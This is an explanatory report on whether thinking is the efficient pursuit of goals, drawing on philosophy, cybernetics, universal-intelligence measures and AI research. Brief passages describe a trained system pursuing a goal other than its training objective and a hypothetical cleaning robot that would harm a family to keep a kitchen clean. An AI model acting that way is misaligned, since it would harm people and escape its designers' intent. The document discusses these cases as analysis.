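# Is thinking the pursuit of goals? Agency in animals, humans and AI systems

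## What is being claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

People mostly notice themselves thinking when they want something and don't yet know how to get it. Some philosophers and AI researchers go further and claim that thinking is the pursuit of goals, so a machine good enough at reaching goals would be a thinker whatever it was made of. Others hold that thinking also involves something else, such as choosing one's goals, understanding the world, or being conscious. The dispute began in the philosophy of mind and now draws on animal psychology and on work with AI systems.

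Four cases show the range of behavior that the word "goal" has to cover. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the air warms or cools and switches the heating on or off. A rat in a cage presses a lever and a food pellet drops. A forty-year-old nurse lies awake wondering whether to retrain as a teacher. An AI agent receives a report that a program crashes. It opens the files, changes a line, runs the program's tests, reads the error message, changes another line, and stops when the tests pass.

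Nearly everyone would say that the nurse thinks and the thermostat doesn't. Yet the thermostat has something like a goal, and reaches it more reliably than most people reach theirs. The nurse has no settled goal, because she is still thinking about which goal to have. The rat and the AI agent are harder to judge. Both do what a thinking creature would do in their place, but watching them succeed isn't enough to find out how they do it.

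### Necessity, sufficiency and identity

"Thinking is goal-directed optimisation" can mean at least three things. The *necessity claim* is that all thinking is the pursuit of some goal. The *sufficiency claim* is that any pursuit of goals that is efficient and general enough is thinking. The *identity claim*, which is stronger than either, is that thinking and the efficient pursuit of goals are the same thing.

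One clear case of thought without a goal would disprove the necessity claim. For example, someone washing dishes might remember a schoolfriend's laugh, then wonder whether the friend still lives by the sea, for no apparent purpose. This is a counterexample if it counts as thinking and serves no hidden goal.

To defeat the sufficiency claim one needs goal pursuit without thought. People often reach for the thermostat here, but it is a poor counterexample, because it is about as far from general as a device can be: it has one target and one switch, and it can't shut a window. A real counterexample would do well at many goals in many surroundings and still turn out, on inspection, not to think. (Philosophers sometimes imagine an enormous table that lists a good response to every possible situation.)

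A thinker that pursues no goals would refute the identity claim, and so would something that pursues goals ably without thinking. The claim could also be false without either counterexample. Even if every animal with a heart also had kidneys, having a heart would not be the same thing as having kidneys. All thinkers might pursue goals, and all able pursuers of goals might think, because some third thing, such as understanding, makes both possible. The identity claim also seems to imply that pursuing a goal more efficiently involves more thinking, but practice often increases efficiency while reducing thought. A driver who has learned a route, for example, gets home sooner and thinks less about it. A defender can answer that the driver's skill covers one route, and that more thought brings more success on roads the driver has never seen.

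The necessity claim is easier to defend if the word "goal" is used loosely, and the sufficiency claim is easier to defend if it is used strictly. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, note that one can credit any object, even a brick, with the objective of doing exactly what it does. In that loose sense the daydream at the sink has a goal too, so the necessity claim is true but empty, and only the words "efficient and general" in the sufficiency claim can exclude bricks. If a creature's goals are only those it represents and plans for, the sufficiency claim becomes far more plausible, but the daydream becomes a serious problem for the necessity claim. Anyone who defends both claims has to use the word in the same sense throughout.

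"Thinking" and "intelligence" are similarly easy to conflate. In *Optimization*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that intelligence "is efficient optimization", meaning the ability to steer events into a small set of preferred outcomes using few resources. On this measure, he called evolution stupid by human standards because it uses vastly more time and material than human engineers do. His reason for the definition was practical, since a machine with enough of this ability could help or destroy humanity whether or not anyone agreed to call it "really" intelligent. To conclude that such a machine *thinks*, one needs the further premise that intelligence in this sense is all there is to thinking.

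### Goals, optimisation and agents

In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, the computer scientist David Abel and the psychologist Mark Ho (2026) describe a goal as a mental state that directs behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it and away from whatever isn't. A woman whose goal is to run the Boston marathon draws up a training plan, eats well and shows up at the starting line. Her goal also combines with other goals and with what she learns. If she wants to avoid injury and finds out that stretching helps, she starts to stretch without being given a new goal. A desire, by contrast, may never affect what she does. A *habit* is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of what the result is now worth, so it can continue long after it has stopped being useful. Abel and Ho do not offer these features as strict conditions for having a goal.

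Engineers often write goals down more crudely. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, each experience gets a number and the goal is to make the accumulated total as large as possible. Some goals can't be written this way. Abel and Ho review a proof that, in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting courses of action into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward based only on the latest situation can express. Suppose a machine must set two switches the same way, both up or both down, and gets points for each switch's position separately. If both matched settings scored higher than both mixed ones, the two matched totals would add up to more than the two mixed totals. But both sums contain the same four numbers, so they are equal, and no choice of points can express the goal.

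An ordering of whole outcomes can accommodate the switches, so it is a better basis for a definition. *Optimisation* is a process that, from many starting points, reliably produces outcomes that rank high on some ordering. The smaller the share of possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one it achieves, the more powerful the process is. Optimisation doesn't require a mind. A marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, but this is very weak optimisation, because a matchstick laid across the bowl can stop the marble.

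An *agent* is a system that acts on its surroundings in ways organised around goals, and *agency* is the capacity to do so. Usage varies widely, especially in AI. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition of the term. OpenAI emphasises that the system accomplishes tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic emphasises that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Philosophers have usually required more of an agent. In the tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces from Aristotle to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, acting intentionally means acting for a reason, which typically pairs a goal with a view of how to attain it.

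It may be best to treat agency as a matter of degree. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system can have more or less of: representing its surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, deciding, planning, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost no agency. A sponge larva has only the precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims towards light, dodges threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny the larva some agency, and they would grant the same to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, though this is far from granting that either one thinks.

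The remaining terms concern what goes on inside a system. A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something and can be correct or mistaken about it. The possibility of error is the most important part of that definition. If someone holds a candle near the thermostat's metal strip, the strip bends and the heating goes off in a cold room. One can describe the strip as mistaken about the room or as a piece of warm metal, and it isn't obvious which description to choose. A *world model* is an internal representation of how the surroundings change, which a system can use to predict the effects of its actions. *Understanding* is a grasp of how the parts of a subject depend on one another. A programmer who understands a crash can explain it and say what would happen if the faulty line were somewhere else. *Deliberation* is weighing considerations before settling what to do, believe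 or aim at. The nurse has to deliberate about what to aim at, because she could plan perfectly well for either career and still not know which to plan for.

### Reaching an outcome and having it as a goal

In *Representation and Agency*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea separates two ideas that talk of "pursuing a goal" tends to blur. He calls an approach to agency *outcome-directed* if it looks only at behaviour, and *goal-directed* if it requires real internal representations. When these terms are applied to systems, an outcome-directed system is one that reliably reaches some outcome, whatever goes on inside it, while a goal-directed system reaches the outcome because it represents it and selects actions by their expected effect on it.

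Imagine two rats that press the lever equally often. One presses because it expects food and wants food. In the other, long training has tied the press to the sight of the lever, and the food no longer enters into it. Both are outcome-directed and only the first is goal-directed, a difference that stays invisible until an experimenter makes the food worthless and watches which rat stops. (Not everyone thinks there is a plain fact to find here: Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.)

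Shea adds that representing goals and calculating how to reach them isn't enough to make something a full agent. A person at a buffet wants to eat and also wants the respect of friends. If they pursued one goal at one moment and undermined it for the other a moment later, they would achieve little, however clever each calculation was. Agents therefore need a fairly stable way of trading goals off against one another. An account based on inner representations has to add this requirement, but a purely behavioural account already includes it, because an observer can only attribute goals to behaviour that forms a coherent pattern.

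The other confusion is between a thing that optimises and a thing that some other process has optimised. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far better than most objects of its size would. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Filan uses this example, which he credits to Abram Demski, to argue against definitions under which a system optimises any quantity that is much higher than it would be without the system. His second example is his liver. Without it he would earn nothing, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

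Hubinger and colleagues use the example of the bottle cap to distinguish systems by their internal workings. They define an optimiser as a system that searches among possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The cap's designer searched in this way, but the cap itself doesn't search. It also fails to meet the broader definition above, since it has no tendency to put spilled water back. Hubinger and colleagues treat most plants as carrying out rules that evolution has already selected, and human brains as running their own searches for ends that evolution did not set. People who choose not to have children, for example, are pursuing something other than the spread of their genes.

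A trained machine can also end up pursuing something other than the objective it was trained on. In a toy case from Hubinger and colleagues, a system learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might head for the doors or for the red objects, because its success in training is consistent with either goal. So the training objective is weak evidence about what the finished system pursues, if it pursues anything.

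### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers train one. In pre-training, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an immense quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly with further examples of the work they want and partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a computer can check, such as correct mathematics or working code. Many models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

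The result is still a network that produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software called scaffolding. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) explains that the core of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a loop that takes the user's input and has the model generate either a reply or a "tool call", which is a request for an action such as running a command or opening a file. The software carries out the request and gives the model the result, and the loop repeats.

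This makes it hard to say where an AI agent's goal is. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, where a visible loop keeps the model acting until the task is done, from implicit agency, where drives are hidden in the system's deeper structure. The agent that fixes the crashing program has a goal in the explicit sense, because a user typed it in. It would take separate evidence to show whether anything in the weights corresponds to that goal or to a different one. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the end goals of such systems, which are free mainly to form sub-goals and plans, while humans and other natural agents also revise their end goals.

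### Five answers

This report considers five competing answers to the question of what thinking is. They don't all reject the same claim. For example, someone can hold that a thinker must be conscious and still accept that every thought serves some goal.

- Thinking consists in the efficient pursuit of goals, whatever the goals are and whatever the pursuer is made of (the *optimisation view*).
- Thinking includes deciding which goals to have, as well as finding the means to them.
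- Thinking is a matter of representing and understanding the world, which a system may or may not put to use in pursuing goals.
- Only a system with purposes of its own, as opposed to purposes that a designer or user has given it, can think.
- Thinking requires phenomenal consciousness, which means that there is something it is like, from the inside, to be the thinker.

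## The case that thinking is the efficient pursuit of goals

Nobody can directly observe another creature's thinking, so psychologists, engineers and AI researchers have looked for behaviour that distinguishes minds from mere mechanisms. Many have settled on the ability to achieve goals despite obstacles. William James treated this ability as a sign of mind in 1890, and by 2007 researchers had turned it into a definition of intelligence expressed as an equation.

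### Fixed ends and varying means

The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), compared Romeo with iron filings. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and never go round its edge. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet if nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another route. He has a fixed end and can keep changing his path to reach it, whereas the filings' path is fixed, so they reach the magnet only if circumstances allow. James's criterion of mind, quoted in *Introduction to William James*, was "the pursuance of future ends and the choice of means for their attainment".

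James offered this as a mark of the presence of mind. An observer can use it to decide when to suspect a mind, but it leaves open what a mind is. But James also thought that knowing and acting belong together. He rejected the picture of the knower as a mirror that passively reflects the world because he saw knowers as active creatures with interests to pursue, a view already close to the necessity claim.

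In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow applied the idea of purpose to machines. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, proposed to study any object by its output, meaning the changes it makes in its surroundings, and by how that output depends on outside events, without considering the object's inner structure. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* explains that the paper grew out of wartime work on a device to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as negative feedback, in which a system acts to shrink the gap between its present state and a target. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* points out that the information going round such a circuit matters, not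 the energy. The same account therefore applies to both nerves and wires.

The thermostat has a purpose in this sense, but it would probably fail James's test because it has only one means to its end. A device that only reduced its distance to Juliet would do no better at the wall than the filings, since getting around the wall may require first moving away from her.

### Problem solving as search

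Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, wrote programs in the 1950s that could take such steps. Their best-known method, means-ends analysis, works backwards from the goal. The program compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference, and looks for an action that removes differences of that kind. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the process.

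Suppose a woman wants to hang a shelf. The shelf is on the floor, and screwing it to the wall would remove the difference between her situation and her goal. The screws need holes, so her new goal is to make holes, which she can do with a drill. The drill's battery is flat, so her next goal is to charge it. She can plug in the charger at once, so she stops analysing and charges the battery, drills the holes and hangs the shelf. Plugging in the charger doesn't bring the shelf any nearer the wall, so a device that only ever moved the shelf closer to the wall would never do it. The method also saves effort. If she had twenty possible actions at each of three steps, there would be 8,000 sequences to consider, and she has looked at only a few of them.

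Most problems don't come with a list of which actions remove which differences, so a problem solver has to invent candidates and test them. AI researchers describe this as a loop in which one part of the system proposes a plan, a world model predicts the result, and another part evaluates it. If the predicted result isn't good enough, the loop starts again with a different plan.

For example, someone who has to cut a hole in a postcard large enough to climb through can rule out bad plans without wasting any postcards. The obvious plan is to cut out the middle and leave a thin frame, but they can predict that a frame made from a card of 15 by 10 centimetres will measure at most 50 centimetres around, which is too tight for an adult's shoulders. They can then work out that the edge of the hole has to be much longer than the edge of the card. Eventually they think of folding the card, cutting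 slits from alternate sides and then cutting along the fold everywhere except at its ends, which turns the card into a long thin loop.

Much of what people call "thinking a problem through" is like this, so the loop is probably the optimisation view's best candidate for what thinking is. In some AI systems, separately trained parts called the actor, the model and the critic do the three jobs. Language models don't have these separate parts, but in their written chains of thought they often try an approach, work out where it leads and abandon it for another.

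### Measuring how much a system achieves

If thinking is the efficient pursuit of goals, it should be possible in principle to measure how well a system pursues them. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed ranking all possible outcomes from best to worst and finding the fraction that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. The base-two logarithm of that fraction's reciprocal is the system's optimisation power in bits, so each additional bit means the fraction is half as large. For example, if a system achieves the second best of eight outcomes, two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good. The reciprocal is 4, so the system has exerted 2 bits of optimisation power. The best outcome would have given 3 bits and the worst 0.

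Counting only works if the outcomes are equally likely to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of an outcome at least this good if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. Two bits then means the default chance of doing at least this well was one in four.

The unit measures how rare a result is, which doesn't always match how hard it was to achieve. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation. An early reader of Yudkowsky's made a similar objection with two tasks for a computer. The first is to print ten million binary digits that are all the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings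 will do, so success earns 9,999,999 bits. The second is to print ten million digits that play as a pleasant song. Many more strings will do, so success earns fewer bits, although the song is obviously the greater feat. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because people see the short program that solves it without noticing any effort. The first task would be harder for something that could only try strings at random.

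This reply is reasonable, but it means that optimisation power alone can't be intelligence. Yudkowsky agreed, so his definition of intelligence also requires efficiency and success across many domains. He had no exact formula for efficiency, and admitted that dividing optimisation power by resources was only a rough way of saying that resources matter. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing steps and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Dividing bits by steps rates them equal, although the second may well be far better designed, because an 80-bit target is 2^40 (about a trillion) times smaller than a 40-bit one.

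The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter concentrated on generality instead. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and summed up what they had in common as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they imagine an agent that exchanges signals with an environment. The agent sends actions and receives observations and rewards. No environment can pay out more than 1 in total. The agent's intelligence, written Υ, is a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect:

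Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum, so simple environments count the most.

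If there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0 in the others would get 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.6 in all three would get 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525 and rank higher. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, below a very simple learner that keeps a table of its observations, its actions and the rewards that followed. The learner can pick up crude regularities in almost any environment, whereas Deep Blue can only play chess.

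A single lucky outcome counts for little on this measure. In one example, a stranger points at \$10 notes one by one and asks "Yes or no?", handing over the note whenever the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note a clever player always says yes, but the stranger has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. The clever player still made the more intelligent choice, because yes was the answer most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

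The most serious technical objection is that the weights depend on the language in which programs are written. A different choice of language (or "reference machine") changes the lengths of programs, and so can change which environments count as simple. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could alter the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple, but had no elegant way of choosing the machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved how severe the problem can be. He constructed a language in which the one-digit program "1" produces any chosen environment, while the program for every other environment has to start with a long row of zeros. Eight zeros are enough to push the combined weight of the other environments below 0.01. If the chosen environment is the specialist's,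 the specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist drops from 0.525 to about 0.3, so the specialist now ranks as more intelligent even though neither agent has changed.

Giving every environment the same weight does not solve the problem either. Hibbard also showed that if all finite worlds of a certain kind count equally, every agent gets the same score, because across such a collection the past gives no information about the future. A useful measure therefore has to give more weight to worlds with patterns. Legg and Hutter justify their weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their effort to tie intelligence to performance in decisions but rejects this justification. No program can compute K exactly, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation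 of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, set out to build a workable test that approximates the ideal.

The optimisation view is still tenable despite this, but "general" in the sufficiency claim has to mean "general across worlds somewhat like ours", and someone has to decide which worlds those are.

Legg and Hutter disagree with Yudkowsky about whether a definition of intelligence should include efficiency. Many definitions do, including one from Newell and Simon in 1976, which refers to appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". Legg and Hutter call such clauses either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the clause adds nothing. If some new kind of computer removed the limits, it would be odd to deny that the resulting, enormously capable machines were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody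 would call it more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller. The two versions of the optimisation view therefore differ on a common counterexample, an enormous table of ready-made responses. Legg and Hutter accept that the table would be intelligent, while Yudkowsky's definition can exclude it as absurdly wasteful.

### One reward and many abilities

Legg and Hutter test an agent on many goals. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, suggest that a single goal would be sufficient, provided the agent pursues it in a rich enough world. They hypothesise that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about their location. An agent that got one point for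 every round pebble it collected might end up studying tides, persuading people to help and founding a company to quarry pebbles.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence comes from board games. Researchers used to divide the game of Go into openings, tactics, endgames and so on, and work on each part separately. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, yet it learned all the parts together and discovered new openings. The same method produced different skills in chess. Silver and colleagues grant that such games are far narrower than the natural world, and they offer no guarantee about how much experience a learner would need there.

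They also don't think prediction would be enough, because a system that only predicts has no principle for choosing what to do. Learning from human examples supplies one, but they expect it to fall short in situations people have never faced. Because today's language models learn from human text before they learn from reward, their success is not a clean test of the hypothesis. Reward might be enough even if developers have found a faster method.

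TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and criticizes it for resting on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. This criticism is partly fair. It is easy to describe any ability an animal has as serving some reward, but hard to say what observation would count against that description. The prediction that a strong enough learner in a rich world will develop general abilities is easier to test and matters more for the sufficiency claim.

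*Reward is enough* describes a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and acquires language and social skills to foresee mess and encourage children to make less of it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that the robot might equally destroy the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents, which would keep the kitchen clean permanently. To prevent this, a person has to supply rules from outside, and do so again whenever the household gets a new pet or a toddler. This is a strong argument against building such a robot, but a weaker one against the hypothesis that reward is enough to produce intelligence, because a machine would need plenty of intelligence to get rid of a family and avoid interference. The example shows that reward may not produce the *kind* of intelligence the robot's designers wanted.

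Glukhov's more fundamental point is that aims can conflict. A real cleaning robot has to trade cleanliness against time, cost and breakages, and he thinks the right trade-off usually has to come from outside the agent. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a journal reply to Silver and colleagues, also discusses rewards that keep a separate score for each objective. Glukhov adds that innovators can typically expect little or no reward, and that many criminals would earn more from honest work. A defender can count "a sense of calling" as part of the innovator's reward, but then the theory risks fitting any behaviour, since anything a person does maximises something.

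### Prediction and steering

*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* is the most recent full statement of the view. It is an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but people group them together because they all turn some other form of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise define intelligence by the work it does, which is predicting what will happen and steering events towards some outcomes over others.

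Predictions can be judged objectively, because there is only one reality to check them against. But some scoring rules reward false confidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a blue sky and a 20 per cent chance of a grey one, and earns points equal to the probability they gave to whatever happens. Honest answers earn 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming to be certain of blue earns 0.8. If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability, honest answers earn the most on average, and anyone who was certain and wrong loses infinitely many points. Developers train language models with this rule. Two good predictors with the same information will tend towards the same predictions, whatever they are made of.

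Steering has no such standard. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s about choices between gambles. It applies to anyone whose preferences meet four conditions:

- They can compare any two gambles.
- Their preferences don't run in circles.
- No outcome is so good or so bad that it outweighs every difference in probability.
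- Adding the same chance of the same third outcome to two gambles doesn't change which of them they prefer.

Such a person chooses *as if* they had given every outcome a number, its utility, and always took the gamble with the highest average utility. The theorem doesn't restrict which outcomes get high numbers. It also takes the probabilities as given, though related results derive a person's beliefs from their choices as well.

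An example from the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows why a ranking alone isn't enough for such choices. Suppose the outcomes from worst to best are A, B, C, D and E. One action gives a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and another gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. If the utilities are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both actions have an expected utility of 2.4. If E is worth slightly more than 4, the second action is better, and if slightly less, the first is. The ranking is the same in every case, so an agent that has to choose under uncertainty needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.

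People who break the conditions can lose out by their own standards. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original drink, three pennies poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. If he later refuses to buy the grapes at a low price, his failure at steering has distorted his prediction of how they taste. They conclude that any mind that does difficult things well must be both predicting and steering, at least implicitly, even though no finite mind meets the conditions perfectly.

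As minds improve, their predictions converge, but they can still pursue different goals. For example, two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. On this view a thinker can have any goal at all, and becoming a better thinker won't by itself change the goal.

The argument so far separates prediction from steering, which leaves room for a system that only predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that a very good predictor could be such a system. Predicting the physical world sometimes requires developing theories and running experiments, and someone building the apparatus may discover halfway through that it needs stronger magnets. A person working on a hard question also has to decide what to consider first, which line of thought to drop and when to check a result. These choices serve an end, so choosing which thoughts to think is itself a form of steering.

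This is the best argument these authors offer for the necessity claim, because on this account even a scientist who wants only to know is pursuing goals. But it applies most clearly to difficult, organised thinking, and barely addresses aimless thought or whether someone could understand a matter without pursuing a goal. It also risks a regress, because if every thought needed an earlier act of thinking to select it, nobody could start thinking. Some thoughts must therefore simply occur, or something other than thinking must select them. The argument supports the claim that thinking *well* usually involves pursuing goals, which is weaker than the claim that all thinking does.

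### The test of natural selection

Natural selection is a famous counterexample to the sufficiency claim. It produced the eye, the bee and the beaver without thinking, yet it searches an immense range of possible organisms and reliably finds ones that are good at leaving descendants. Silver and colleagues describe it as maximising fitness.

Yudkowsky uses narrowness to exclude the bee, which builds hives but not dams, and the beaver, which builds dams but not hives. A human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. He can't easily exclude natural selection this way, because it produced both hives and dams, and he accepts that it works across very different domains, though less well than people do. He therefore relies mainly on its inefficiency, for which he called evolution stupid. Natural selection has to experiment with real organisms, and has had 3.85 billion years and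 perhaps 10^44 attempts. He thinks human engineers with the same opportunities would have produced far better designs, and he puts natural selection's intelligence at zero.

Legg and Hutter can appeal to speed of learning, but not to efficient use of computing power, which their definition excludes. They note that something that tries a vast number of possible solutions may eventually succeed without much intelligence, and their measure favours agents that learn quickly from what they have seen.

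Both replies deny that natural selection thinks, but they make its failure to think a matter of degree. A computer that bred designs by random variation and selection, so quickly and with so few resources that it beat human engineers at most tasks, would be highly intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition. Many people would still hesitate to say that it thought, because it would not understand why any of its designs worked. Yudkowsky explains the human engineer's advantage over natural selection by her ability to abstract, which lets her rule out whole classes of designs without building any of them. This explanation is convincing, but it concerns how she works, so anyone who relies on it is defining thinking partly by what goes on inside the thinker, and not only by its results.

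### From intelligence to thinking

The recent authors all define intelligence by the work it does. Legg and Hutter want to build powerful and flexible machines, so they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. They allow that something might be intelligent in an abstract sense without having any goal, but they set the possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. They also reject a psychologist's definition of intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, because it leaves "abstract thinking" to be defined. Yudkowsky and Soares invite readers to use the word differently in other contexts if they like. By their definition, the chess program Stockfish does part of intelligence's work when it forces checkmate, and the stock market does another part when it forecasts share prices, though this doesn't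 commit them to saying that a stock market thinks.

The sufficiency claim still needs the extra premise that anything that performs the functions of intelligence well enough, over a wide enough range of problems, thereby thinks. We could make this premise true by definition, but then we would learn nothing from it about thinking as people ordinarily understand it.

Legg and Hutter's answer to the philosopher John Searle suggests a better defence. Searle argued that a system could give intelligent replies in Chinese without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter respond that if understanding improves an agent's performance somewhere, their measure already reflects it, and if it makes no measurable difference, it doesn't matter for their purposes. They say the same about consciousness and creativity. Anyone who claims that thinking requires something more must therefore explain either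 what it does or why it matters if it does nothing. This is a fair challenge, but it doesn't establish the premise. Understanding could improve performance without being the same thing as performance, just as strong muscles make a runner faster without being the same thing as speed. Legg and Hutter also expressly decline to claim that something doesn't exist if it makes no measurable difference.

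The other defence is that perhaps no system with limited time and memory can handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems unless it tests plans against a model of the world. A table of answers would be too large, and blind trial and error would be too slow. If so, anything efficient and general enough will think, and the sufficiency claim is true. But thinking would then be the testing of plans, and efficiency would be its usual result, so this defence of the sufficiency claim gives up the identity claim.

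## The case that thinking also decides which goals to have

The optimisation view defines intelligence as how well a system pursues a given goal. This fits a long tradition in philosophy, which holds that we can use reason to find means to our ends but not to decide which ends to have. Critics reply that people also think about what to aim at, and that much of this thinking isn't a search for means.

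### Reason as an instrument

The Scottish philosopher David Hume wrote in 1739 that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A man who believes that the ice on a pond is thin will stay off it only if he also wants to keep dry. Reasoning can correct him if he is wrong about the ice, but not minding a soaking isn't a mistake of reasoning. According to *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, a fully rational person in Aristotle's sense also had to choose the right end, whereas since Thomas Hobbes and Hume rationality has meant seeking the best means to any end, "wise or unwise".

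Herbert Simon, whose early programs worked backwards from a goal, held Hume's view of reason in general. As a student in Chicago in the 1930s, he wrote a paper on how Milwaukee's city government divided scarce funds between competing aims. In *Simon and Knight*, Spender (2024) recounts that Simon realised the facts had no definite meaning until someone had chosen what to value. Half a century later, in *Reason in Human Affairs*, Simon called reason "wholly instrumental" and added that any attempt to justify one's values by logic only leads back to other values that one has assumed. One of his examples of a problem that reason can solve is finding the cheapest adequate diet. Once someone has stated how much of each vitamin and mineral is enough, the answer depends only on the foods and their prices.

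The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. A highly intelligent machine might never acquire those beliefs, or might have other desires strong enough to override them.

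By "intelligence" Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means, which he distinguishes from rationality. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday, which Parfit thought irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning. Skill with means can probably serve any end, as the orthogonality thesis implies, but the thesis leaves open whether thinking also includes reasoning well or badly about ends.

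### Working out what an end amounts to

Aristotle seems at first to agree with Simon. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what leads to our ends, not about the ends themselves, since a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* paraphrases this as "deliberation is of means". The philosopher Aurel Kolnai contradicted it in the title of an essay, "Deliberation Is of Ends".

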